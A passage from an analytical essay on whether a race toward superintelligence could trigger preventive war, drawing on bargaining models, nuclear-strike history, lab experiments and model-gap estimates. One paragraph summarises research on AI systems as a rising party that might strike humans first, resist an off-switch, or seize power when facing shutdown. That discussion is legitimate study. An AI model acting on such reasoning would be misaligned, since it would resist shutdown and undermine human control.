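- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean. In that case, they say, the United States would have no reason to race. This is too quick, because it might race for prosperity, or to finish before its rivals caught on.
- It might conceal its progress. They think this unlikely given the construction, energy and supplies involved. That is convincing about the existence of a large project, but less so about how close the project is to success.
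- Its rivals might expect to win. This requires a very close race, which would leave no spare time for safety.

The paper's discussion of espionage suggests another alternative to attack. A rival that can steal the project's results may be able to keep pace, although the United States would then gain little from racing. Deterrence might also prevent an attack, or the rising state might offer a bargain, though the first premise would make its promises hard to believe.

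Katzke and Futerman then describe the race as a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the coordination game in the RAND model. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough.

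The conclusion is sensitive to the payoff for being left behind. The paper itself describes being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case outcome. If that outcome were worth −100 instead of 0, a state would need about 93 percent confidence before it cooperated. One reply is that racing is disastrous too, since it may lead to war, loss of control of the AI or the end of democracy in the country that wins. If racing were worth −50 whatever the other state did, the required confidence would fall to about 45 percent. Whether imperfect verification is good enough depends on which disaster each government fears more, and the structure of the game does not determine that.

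Verification also has to detect cheating early enough for the other state to respond. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would not cheat if cheating were visible, because the other state would start racing too. But this would not deter a state that could cheat and still finish first. They also suggest that the fear of conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty, a hope shared by supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. However, Katzke and Futerman's game does not include attack as a move, so it cannot show whether the threat of attack would be credible.

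### From superintelligence to war in four steps

A more direct argument applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence without modelling the race at all:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Other states could not then punish it for breaking its promises.
3. They therefore have no reason to trust promises that it makes beforehand.
4. At least one of them would rather attack than depend on the winner's goodwill.

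The second step is true by definition, because a state that others could still punish effectively would not have a decisive advantage. The third applies Fearon's reasoning about commitment and is mostly sound, but it leaves out reasons for keeping a promise that do not depend on punishment. A state made enormously rich by superintelligence might lose little by sharing some of the wealth, and its own laws or the design of its AI systems might restrain it. A rival would struggle to verify any of this in advance, but as Patell and Guest argue, the rival may not need to be certain.

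The first and fourth steps are assumptions. The first is a technical forecast. The fourth compares the danger of waiting with the losses from attacking, and whether the formal condition for war is met depends on how destructive the war would be and how much power the declining state expects to lose. Without numbers for both, the argument shows only that preventive war over superintelligence could be rational.

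On this account, the rival fears having no guarantee of how the winner will behave. It would much prefer a reliable share in the benefits of the winner's superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war.

Private information could make matters worse. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not the algorithms it runs, and developers may keep their best systems for internal use. Two governments could then disagree about who was ahead, and each might demand more than the other would give. Spies would reduce this uncertainty, but they might also reveal that the rival was further ahead than expected.

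### Whether speed helps or harms

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes two opposite views of how the speed of development affects the risk of war. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments do not know their rivals' capabilities or intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, and argues that a quicker and more open path could be safer. Once AGI exists, governments might use it to simulate crises and predict how rivals will react.

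Brundage thinks that speed itself is the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might feel compelled to strike, even on incomplete information. Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene, though that would be an accident rather than a commitment problem.

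The formal model's condition for war supports Brundage on the commitment problem, since the same loss of power is more likely to cause war when it happens quickly. Better information does not reduce this risk, because the states in the model already have complete information. In a fast and open race, each government might see exactly how long it had left to attack.

Kreps is mainly concerned with wars of misjudgement, which that model leaves out. A shorter period of ambiguity could well make such wars less likely. If the chance of one is 2 percent a year, the total risk over 20 years is about 33 percent. Shortening the period to five years reduces the total risk as long as the annual risk stays below about 7.8 percent. Neither author gives figures like these, but the dispute depends on them, because a faster race lasts fewer years but is probably more dangerous in each.

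The risk of preventive war also depends on how much power AGI would shift. Kreps treats AGI as "cognitive infrastructure" for prediction and planning, not mainly as a weapon. If it hardly changed who would win a war, the condition for preventive war would not be met, however fast AGI arrived. But she accepts that a state such as China might see an advantage in using it secretly for crisis modelling or deception. A system that could predict an opponent's moves would surely have military value.

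Kreps's argument assumes that governments can observe at least the scale of each other's training and the results of published tests. She accepts that an open state may lose out to a secretive one, so the volume's editors ask whether competition would make transparency less likely. If it did, a faster race would combine a rapid shift in power with the ambiguity she wants to avoid.

### AI as the rising party

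Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same theory to a conflict in which humanity is the declining party and AI systems are the rising one. He assumes that the systems have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans, since much stronger systems would have no need to bargain with us. He expects their power to grow because more data and computing power improve them, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because they may help to improve themselves. Humans might then attack before the systems became too strong, or the systems might anticipate this and attack first. Some obvious compromises would also shift power, since an AI system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker from then on. Goldstein proposes a cap on increases in capability, which fits Fearon's finding that states can bargain peacefully over gradual shifts in power.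 The analogy with states is weakest at the start, because humans can decide not to build the rising party, an option that a declining state rarely has. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models when a self-interested AI system that humans might shut down would do better to seize power than to cooperate.

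## The historical record of preventive attacks on rising rivals

Countries gain and lose power all the time, usually without anyone going to war over it. The models explain why a declining state might attack, but not how often one does. To measure how often, researchers need to know what leaders expected, because a preventive attack is a response to a forecast, and forecasts are much harder to collect than figures for armies and budgets.

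### Expected shifts and the outbreak of war

Lindley's *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) estimates that 29 percent of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 percent. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine may be a more recent case. *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) argues that fear of a shifting military balance fits Russia's decision to invade, as it does China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956.

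The preventive motive is evidently common among wars, but a count of wars leaves out the shifts in power that ended peacefully. The share of comparable shifts that led to war in those two centuries would be one in ten if rivals went through 230 of them, but only one in a hundred if they went through 2,300.

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, test whether expected shifts in power make war more likely. Historical figures can miss these shifts, because a declining state that attacks and wins may prevent the shift it feared. Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model of future power and used it to estimate each state's expected chance of winning a later war. They found that when this chance rises for one state in a pair, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it.

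This is fairly direct support for the theory. But the estimates are a proxy for leaders' beliefs, and leaders may have been more or less frightened than the estimates warranted. War between any two states is also so rare that the risk can remain very small even after a large proportional increase.

Uncertainty about a coming shift in power seems to make preventive war less likely. Bas and Schub (2017), in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, argue that the usual models predict too many wars because they assume that states know about shifts in advance. When states in their model have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause wars, but less often. A doctoral dissertation at Vanderbilt University, *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, reports that in the data, large expected shifts provoke war less when there is more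 uncertainty about them. If the same is true of AI, the disagreement over when anyone will build AGI may make attack less likely, but a run of unmistakable progress could end that protection.

Debs and Monteiro argue that uncertainty about whether a rival is arming in secret causes preventive war. Uncertainty about how much a known programme will achieve has the opposite effect, because it makes waiting look less dangerous.

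### Who attacks whom

In the basic model, a declining state's incentive to attack depends on how far its chances of winning will fall, and little on whether they start at 90 percent or 50. Schub argues in *Unfair Fights* that the starting point matters because a state loses less when it fights a weak opponent than a strong one, and the result is more certain. If we treat a war as a single draw with probability *p* of winning, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when one side has a 90 percent chance. A risk-averse government will therefore tolerate a larger adverse shift from an equal than from a much weaker rival.

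He tested this on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes and 16 shifts in capability among major powers. He measured the starting balance by the declining state's share of the pair's military spending. The estimated probability of preventive conflict was 16 percent for Egypt and Iraq, a nearly equal pair with a share of 0.44, and about 37 percent for the United States and Iraq, where the share was 0.98.

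Schub finds his results reassuring about the United States and China because they are much closer to parity. In an AI race led by the stronger military power, the declining state would lack the military superiority associated with the higher figure. However, nearly all of his cases are nuclear programmes, and the major-power sample is very small. He also notes that expected shifts in power do not occur at random. Weak states with powerful enemies may be especially likely to seek nuclear weapons, and may have been at risk of attack anyway. His published article keeps the main conclusion that the risk is greatest when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state.

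### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A nuclear programme is the closest historical equivalent to an AI project that might transform the balance of power. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. In these cases, the expected shift in power would have come from acquiring the bomb. They found that a state was more likely to attack a programme, or seriously consider it, if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the programme's owner was highly autocratic and if their foreign policy interests diverged.

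The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The association is clear but imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8 on the model's scale, which is not a probability scale. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. Their rerun makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not test the finding on new cases.

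More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to deter attacks, but accounts of individual decisions suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because its officials feared condemnation. President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback", even though he thought the military task would be easy.

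Fuhrmann acknowledges that many of the considerations in his survey were not significant in the statistical analysis. Attacks are so rare that a real effect could easily go undetected, and leaders who expect a terrible war may never consider an attack seriously enough to leave a record.

Most attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and a raid in November 1943 set back production by a few months. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

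Sabotage is harder to count than air strikes. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, mentions covert action against Iraqi and Iranian scientists, equipment bound for Iraq and the software that ran Iranian centrifuges. These are preventive attacks in the wider sense used here, so counting only air strikes understates how often states have tried to slow a rival's programme.

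Fuhrmann's survey also includes many plans that came to nothing:

| Programme | Who considered attacking it | When |
|---|---|---|
| China | United States | Early 1960s |
| Israel | Egypt | 1967 |
| South Africa | Soviet Union | 1970s |
| Pakistan | India, with Israeli help | 1982, 1984 and 1986–87 |
| India | Pakistan | 1984 |
| North Korea | South Korea, then the United States | 1991 and 1994 |

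All six of these countries have built nuclear weapons, while Iraq and Syria never did. But the raids may not explain the difference. Iraq and Syria were easier to attack because each depended on one main facility, and neither was close to having a bomb.

### Cases of attack

#### Germany, 1914

The German general staff saw Russia enlarging its army and improving its railways, and expected Germany's position to be much worse by about 1917. Fearon put much weight on this fear, but historians have long disagreed about German leaders' motives. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that Germany was making a bid for dominance, in which case Russia's growth would explain the timing of the war better than Germany's aim. Others think German leaders mainly wanted to rescue Austria-Hungary and gambled that Russia would stay out. A government can have all of these motives at once, which is one reason to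 treat any count of "preventive wars" with caution.

Those who hoped for a quick victory badly underestimated the losses. About two million German soldiers died and the monarchy fell. The war also brought down the Russian Empire, so in a narrow sense it stopped the rise that Germany had feared. Within a generation, though, Germany faced a much stronger Soviet Union.

#### Osirak, 1981

After Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel. The attack did limited immediate harm. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Iraq was already fighting Iran. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes and international inspectors had been monitoring it, but this did not reassure Israel. Fuhrmann explains that rivals with a history of conflict tend to assume the worst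 about each other, and that Iraq's hostile statements added to Israel's suspicion.

Whether the raid worked is still disputed. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. France's refusal to help the programme afterwards was a real setback. But Braut-Hegghammer says that Iraq intended the reactor to provide experience, not plutonium for weapons, and that the raid prompted a far more determined effort to get a bomb. She writes that by the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make one. No one can know how fast Iraq would have moved if Israel had left the reactor alone.

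#### Iraq, 2003

Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the American invasion of Iraq as a preventive war to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Some critics think the weapons were a pretext or only one of several motives. In any case, Iraq no longer had an active nuclear weapons programme for the invasion to delay. American leaders had expected a short war, but the invasion led to a long occupation and an insurgency, in which thousands of American soldiers and far more Iraqis died.

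The Iraq case fits Debs and Monteiro's account better than the simplest commitment problem. Iraq was not about to grow much stronger, but it could not convince the United States of that. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* adds that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. One possible reason is that an effective threat discourages most states that would otherwise arm, so a larger share of the remaining suspects are innocent.

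#### Iran, 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought that an attack on Iran was less likely than the media implied, because Iran had never fought an open war with Israel or the United States, its nuclear facilities were spread over many sites, and it could rebuild them without much foreign help. Israel and the United States bombed the programme in June 2025. By then the first of these conditions had changed, since Israel and Iran had fired directly on each other's territory in 2024. The attack does not refute the finding about violent conflict, but it shows that conditions that make an attack less likely can change quickly.

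Israeli leaders had for years described an Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's existence. The risks of an attack were also well known, and Fuhrmann had listed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz among them. President Trump said that the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. Reuters was more cautious in *Sneak Bombings, Murdering Scientists Delay but Not Stop Nuke Development* (2025), writing that the strikes would test the widely held view that bombing can delay a determined programme but not end it. Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* noted that the damage to enrichment facilities was difficult to assess. In the weeks that followed, American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years.

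In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. *Attacking Iran's nuclear programme could drive it towards a bomb, experts warn* describes the attack as an attempt to settle a 24-year standoff over the programme, and reports fears that it would push Iran into building a bomb in secret. A second campaign so soon after the first suggests the attackers did not think the first had solved their problem. It is too early to judge how much the two campaigns have delayed an Iranian bomb.

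During the 2026 war Iran also struck commercial data centres in the Gulf states. The strikes show that a government at war may treat data centres as targets, but not that states attack to stop a rival's AI. Iran was already fighting, and the sites were commercial and in countries that were not about to overtake it through AI. Similarly, during the Iran-Iraq War, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant at Bushehr, in raids that Fuhrmann describes as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets.

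### Cases of restraint

#### The United States and the Soviet Union before 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. The foreseeable loss of such a large advantage to a hostile dictatorship should have created nearly ideal conditions for preventive war. Some Americans argued for one, and calls for strikes continued into the 1950s. In June 1950 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, publicly ruled out preventive war.

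A war would have been extremely destructive. The early American arsenal was small, and Soviet forces could have overrun much of Western Europe even while bombs fell on Soviet cities. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In mid-1949 American intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't have a bomb until 1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. Leaders could therefore put off deciding whether to attack, and the monopoly ended before they had to choose. Many of them also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong, a consideration the basic models leave out.

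#### The United States and China, 1963–64

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, he feared that China's political system and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had one. Officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities or sending saboteurs from Taiwan. They decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

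This case closely fits the statistical profile of a likely attack. China was autocratic, it had opposed American interests across Asia, and its troops had fought Americans in Korea a decade earlier. The United States was far stronger, so Schub's result also points towards an attack. The United States didn't attack, which is good evidence that the expected downsides of attacking matter more than the 2010 analysis suggests.

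The fears also seem to have been exaggerated. Fuhrmann cites research on more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, in which nuclear-armed states were no more successful than others at forcing an adversary to change course. Kennedy could not have known this, and a future government will have even less experience to draw on when it judges what a rival could do with advanced AI.

### Threats that leave no trace

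These comparisons all omit cases of successful deterrence. A government that expects an attack may never start a programme, so researchers have neither a power shift nor a war to count. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts this when arming is visible.

The effect could be large. Suppose that 100 governments consider building a weapon that would alarm their rivals. Eighty give up the idea because they expect to be attacked. The other 20 go ahead, and rivals attack two of them. A researcher who studied those 20 programmes would conclude that the risk was one in ten, although 82 of the 100 might have been attacked if all had gone ahead. But the historical record would look the same if the 80 had instead given up because the weapon was too expensive, and nobody would have attacked them.

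Fuhrmann and Kreps included attacks that states considered but did not carry out, but this helps only a little because it still leaves out the programmes that never began. Their finding about autocracies has a similar weakness. Every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, but several democracies with programmes, such as Britain, France and Australia, had powerful allies. Fuhrmann says it would have been unthinkable for the United States to bomb British facilities in the early 1950s.

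The low number of attacks is therefore not enough to establish how states would respond to an AI programme that openly promised decisive power. It is evidence against the idea that fear of a rival's growth leads almost automatically to attack, since governments many times pursued programmes that alarmed their enemies, and those enemies usually did not attack.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

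In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Most historical examples of large, rapid shifts in power therefore come from weapons, especially nuclear weapons. AI might strengthen a state's economy, army and science at the same time, and there is no close precedent for how rivals would react.

The most obvious difference is civilian use, though the difference is one of degree. Osirak and Bushehr were also civilian facilities, and India used a Canadian-supplied research reactor to make its first nuclear device. But ordinary people have no direct use for a plutonium reactor, while many people and businesses use AI. An attack on the data centres that run it would be harder to justify because it would interrupt their work, and the victim's allies might depend on the same services. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026),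 in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity" by a nuclear-armed rival.

AI progress is also hard to observe. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't easily be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often unreliable. No single event would reveal a decisive advantage in AI the way a nuclear test reveals that a country has a bomb.

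Destroying an AI project's facilities would also achieve less. Israel could set back Iraq and Syria by destroying one site in each country. In 1991 the United States missed some of Iraq's nuclear facilities because it did not know they existed or where they were. An AI developer can copy a trained model, but not a reactor, to another site, and its researchers would still know how to build the next model. An attack would do more damage if the project needed a very large number of scarce chips in a few places, because the chips would take time to replace.

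Private firms build and operate much of the most advanced AI, in several countries. A state that wanted to stop an American company might have to attack a site in a third country, starting a conflict with a government that was not its rival. Private development may also make it harder for the rising state to reassure others, because a government may struggle to make promises about what its companies will develop, even if it could promise not to build a bomb in its own laboratories.

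The two leading countries in AI already have nuclear weapons, which is the difference from past cases that matters most for the danger of war. Fuhrmann describes no peacetime attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state. The closest case is the 1969 border crisis, when the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities after China had built a small arsenal. The Soviet Union held back even though it was much stronger, an advantage that neither the United States nor China could count on against the other.

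## Laboratory experiments, surveys and crisis games

Historians cannot observe how 1914 would have gone with a weaker Russia, and as Schub noted, shifts in power do not happen to states at random. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly choose who faces a shift and keep everything else the same. In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned the conditions that produce a commitment problem to estimate its effect on how people bargain. Participants in such experiments usually play for small sums, and "war" is a lottery that both players pay to enter.

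### A bargaining game with a power shift

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, had 72 students play a version of Fearon's model for money. A computer paired them anonymously and made one member of each pair the rising player and the other the declining player. In each round, the rising player offered a division of one point, worth a dollar. If the declining player accepted, both took their shares and might go on to another round. If the declining player refused, each paid 0.2 points and the computer drew a winner, who received the whole point in that round and in any later ones. The declining player had a 70 percent chance of winning this draw in the first round, but 30 percent from the second round onwards. Both players knew all the numbers.

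Half of the students played a short game, in which each round had a 30 percent chance of leading to another. The other half played a long game, in which the chance was 70 percent. The short game averaged about 1.4 rounds and the long one about 3.3. The chance of another round has the same effect as the discount factor *D* in the formal models, because players value a benefit less if they may never reach it.

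In the long game, fighting in the first round is worth 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13 points on average to the declining player. After the shift, a fight is worth only 0.8, and the rising player has no reason to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.56, even if the declining player gets the whole first point, so the model predicts that the declining player will reject every offer. In the short game, fighting at once is worth 0.80, and an offer of about 0.73 is enough to prevent it. With these odds and costs, the prediction changes from peace to war when the chance of another round rises above one half.

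In Tingley's game, the prospect of further dealings makes cooperation harder, because a declining player who accepts an offer will have to live with worse terms for longer. If the long game had stopped after two rounds at most, fighting would have been worth 0.99 and the best peace 1.07, so the same shift in power would not have led to war. Political scientists call this prospect "the shadow of the future" and usually expect it to help cooperation, as it can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

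### How often the students fought

Each session had 12 students. Each student played the other 11 once, then played them all a second time. Before starting, they had to answer every question correctly in a quiz on the rules. Tingley paid them $10 for turning up plus their points from one of the two runs, chosen at random. They earned an average of $17 in the short game and $24 in the long one, for about an hour's work.

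The table gives the share of first-round offers that declining players rejected.

| Offers to the declining player | Run | Short game | Long game |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offers | First | 55% | 54% |
| All offers | Second | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.5 | First | 38% | 48% |
| At least 0.5 | Second | 45% | 61% |
| At least 0.7 | First | 24% | 43% |
| At least 0.7 | Second | 35% | 61% |

The model predicts that players will never fight in the short game and always fight in the long one. The students' behavior was far from both predictions. In the first run, they fought about equally often in both games. In the second, they fought more in the long game, as the model predicts, but the evidence for that difference is not strong. If the chance of another round had no effect, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about 8 percent of the time.

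The result is much clearer for generous offers, where the two predictions differ most. Among offers of at least 0.7 in the second run, the rejection rate was 26 percentage points higher in the long game. Players chose these offers themselves, so the comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups. But offers were higher on average in the long game, which should have made rejection less common there.

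Rising players caused some of the fighting in the short game by offering too little. Their average offer was 0.56 in the first run and 0.63 in the second, well below the 0.73 they needed. By the model's standards, declining players were right to reject most such offers. Rejecting an offer of exactly 0.7 was also right, but it was worth only about three cents more than accepting, so small errors of judgement could easily have affected these choices.

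Players' choices in the long game are harder to explain. A declining player who accepted an offer of 0.8 gave up about 77 cents on average, yet in the second run declining players accepted 39 percent of offers of 0.7 or more. Some may have disliked the gamble, which carried a 30 percent chance of losing the draw, getting nothing and still paying the cost. Others may not have thought far enough ahead to see how bad the later offers would be.

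Tingley thinks the students were learning, since the gap between the two games grew with experience. He also ran the long game with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games that covered how the threat of punishment can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Students who had heard the lecture were an estimated 9 percent more likely to reject an offer, although its content might well have made them more peaceful. The 95 percent interval ran from 5 percent less likely to 25 percent more likely. This is weak evidence, but it does not support the hope that a better grasp of strategy would by itself prevent preventive war.

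A separate experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, which Tingley cites, used a different model and also found that a longer future led to more conflict. This would be hard to show with data on real governments because leaders' discount rates are so hard to observe. Tingley quotes Ripsman and Levy's view that democratic leaders in particular tend to have short time horizons, which makes them less inclined to fight now over a later threat. A lasting advantage in AI could make leaders who care about the distant future more inclined to fight now, since their country would have to live with the result for decades.

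### Shifting power compared with private information

All of Tingley's students faced the same shift in power, so his experiment cannot show how much they would have fought without one. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested the effect of the commitment problem and found that it sharply increased conflict. He also tested private information, the other main rationalist explanation for war, and found that it made no significant difference to how often conflict occurred when power was shifting.

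If this result carries over to states, the openness Kreps favours in AI development would do little to reduce the danger from a shift in power that both sides can foresee. But a statistically insignificant difference may still be real, and private information could matter much more when power is stable.

Quek also studies Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, and argues that the agreement between the two methods makes the causal claim more convincing. By late that year, an American embargo was draining Japan's oil reserves while the United States was building a much larger fleet, so Japanese leaders had good reason to think their position would only get worse. The case makes it more plausible that the mechanism works outside the laboratory, but it is a single case. The embargo was also a response to Japanese expansion, so Japan's leaders could have halted their decline by giving up some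 of their conquests.

### Emotion and the ability to look ahead

Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017), in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, suggest that emotionally aroused people are less prone to commitment problems, although a common worry about crises is that frightened leaders will attack in a panic. They ran two laboratory experiments on changes in bargaining power and measured arousal through changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. People rejected offers when they expected their opponent to become more powerful, but arousal interfered with the strategic thinking that leads to such rejections.

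The explanation is that preventive attack takes foresight. A declining player has to predict what the rising player will offer in the next round and use that prediction to decide what to do now. Someone too agitated to do this may accept the current offer. The same failure could also explain why Tingley's students accepted some of the generous offers in the long game.

Emotion does not necessarily make war less likely. An angry or frightened government might attack for reasons unrelated to the future balance of power, such as revenge or a mistaken belief that an attack is already under way. Skin conductance shows how aroused people are but not what they feel, and fear of a rival may affect a decision differently from excitement at the chance of winning. Governments also make most decisions about AI over months, with staff whose job is to think several moves ahead. These calm, deliberate conditions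 are closer to those in which people do fall into commitment problems.

In their follow-up experiment, Renshon and colleagues imitated features of the institutions that are supposed to solve commitment problems, and found that these features helped. This encouraging result suggests that people respond to a commitment device when they have one. But participants in a laboratory can rely on the researcher to apply the rules, whereas rival states would have to build the device themselves and then trust it. Tingley proposed further tests of possible remedies, including Chadefaux's idea of letting players bargain over power itself, and cheap talk, meaning promises that players can make without giving anything up.

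### From students to governments

All of these experiments can be criticized for using students who might lose a dollar to study governments that might lose a war. The formal models depend only on the relative sizes of the payoffs, which the experiments can reproduce. But small stakes could still distort the results in either direction. People might fight more readily to escape subjugation than to save 50 cents, but they might also be far more reluctant to fight if fighting killed people.

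Tingley's game provides little evidence about the second possibility because fighting cost each player only 0.2 points, while the whole prize was worth an average of 3.33. The model predicts that a declining player in the long game will stop fighting only when its own cost rises above about 1.33 points. The harm from nuclear retaliation would far exceed the equivalent of that threshold. Tingley suggested varying the costs in later experiments, which would show whether people stop fighting where the model predicts.

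The shift in power was also unusually clear, since players knew that it would come after the first round and would be 40 percentage points. In the long game, a shift of just over 15 points would have made war rational, so the students faced an easy case. Governments in an AI race have no such certainty. If Tingley had told the declining players only the probability of a shift, with the odds otherwise staying at 70 percent in their favour, they should have fought if that probability was above about 39 percent. Such an experiment would test Bas and Schub's claim that uncertainty makes preventive war less common, and it would be closer to the position of a government watching a rival's AI programme.

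Tingley's instructions did not describe the game as a conflict between states. This kept the students' political views from affecting the results, but it also removed moral objections to attacking, which seem to have mattered to American leaders before 1949. A student who would reject an offer on a screen might not order an air strike on a country that had done nothing yet.

Officials may behave differently from students in other ways. Tingley cites research by Mintz and colleagues that found the two groups looked for different information when making decisions about conflict. He expects people with more experience of shifting power to behave as the model predicts sooner, which would mean more fighting in the long game and less in the short one. This is a guess, but the improvement between his two runs gives it some support.

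### Promises, public opinion and crisis games

None of these experiments tested whether a rival would believe an American or Chinese promise of restraint. Surveys can approach that question by describing a promise to different groups, changing one detail between them, and comparing their answers. Patell and Guest cite Cebul and colleagues (2021) for the claim that a reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurances more credible. But a state earns that reputation while others can still punish it, so even decades of good behaviour might not reassure a rival that feared the state would gain a decisive advantage.

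Foreign officials may also judge a government by the record of its country's companies. Patell and Guest quote a study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the capabilities of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to American state power. If foreign officials treat companies as part of the state, they could trust a careful promise from Washington much less after an American developer announced that it meant to dominate the field.

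Public opinion matters on the attacking side too, since a government may hesitate to launch an attack that its voters would condemn. Tingley cites earlier research in which conservatives supported preventive war more than others. The students in his experiment were mostly liberal, so a more typical group might have fought more often. But he sees no reason why political views would change how people respond to a longer future, which was the effect he set out to measure. Survey support is also a poor guide to what voters would tolerate once retaliation began.

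Crisis games are more realistic than laboratory experiments but much less controlled. Teams play governments in an imagined crisis and can choose from a wide range of moves, such as sabotage, negotiation, an arms build-up or doing nothing. This can reveal options that a model omits and misunderstandings that its assumptions rule out. One team might believe that its lead in AI will take five years to become decisive, while its rival expects this to take six months. The first team would see no urgency in offering reassurance, and the second might attack before any offer came.

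The number of teams that attack in such a game is not an estimate of how likely governments are to do so. The designers decide how threatening the rival looks, how much time is left and whether sabotage will work, and each of these choices can change the result. Most games also have too few teams to separate the effect of a deadline from that of the players' temperaments.

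## What can be measured of the current race and of governments' conduct

Governments in the real race have to estimate how far ahead one side is and how quickly its lead is growing, which the designers of a crisis game can set themselves. The public data mostly measures how well AI models do on tests, but a commitment problem depends on what each side could win by fighting.

### How far apart the models are

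Researchers usually measure how far a follower trails the leader in months. They find an older model from the leader that performed about as well as the follower's newest one, and count the time between the two releases. Recent estimates mostly concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many leading Chinese developers release their models this way, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed.

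Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Open-weight models* also lists a later estimate for cyber skills alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with American models in five fields. DeepSeek published its own estimate, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes.

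| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, overall score | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, five fields | About 8 months |
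| DeepSeek, spring 2026 | V4 against the best models | 3–6 months |

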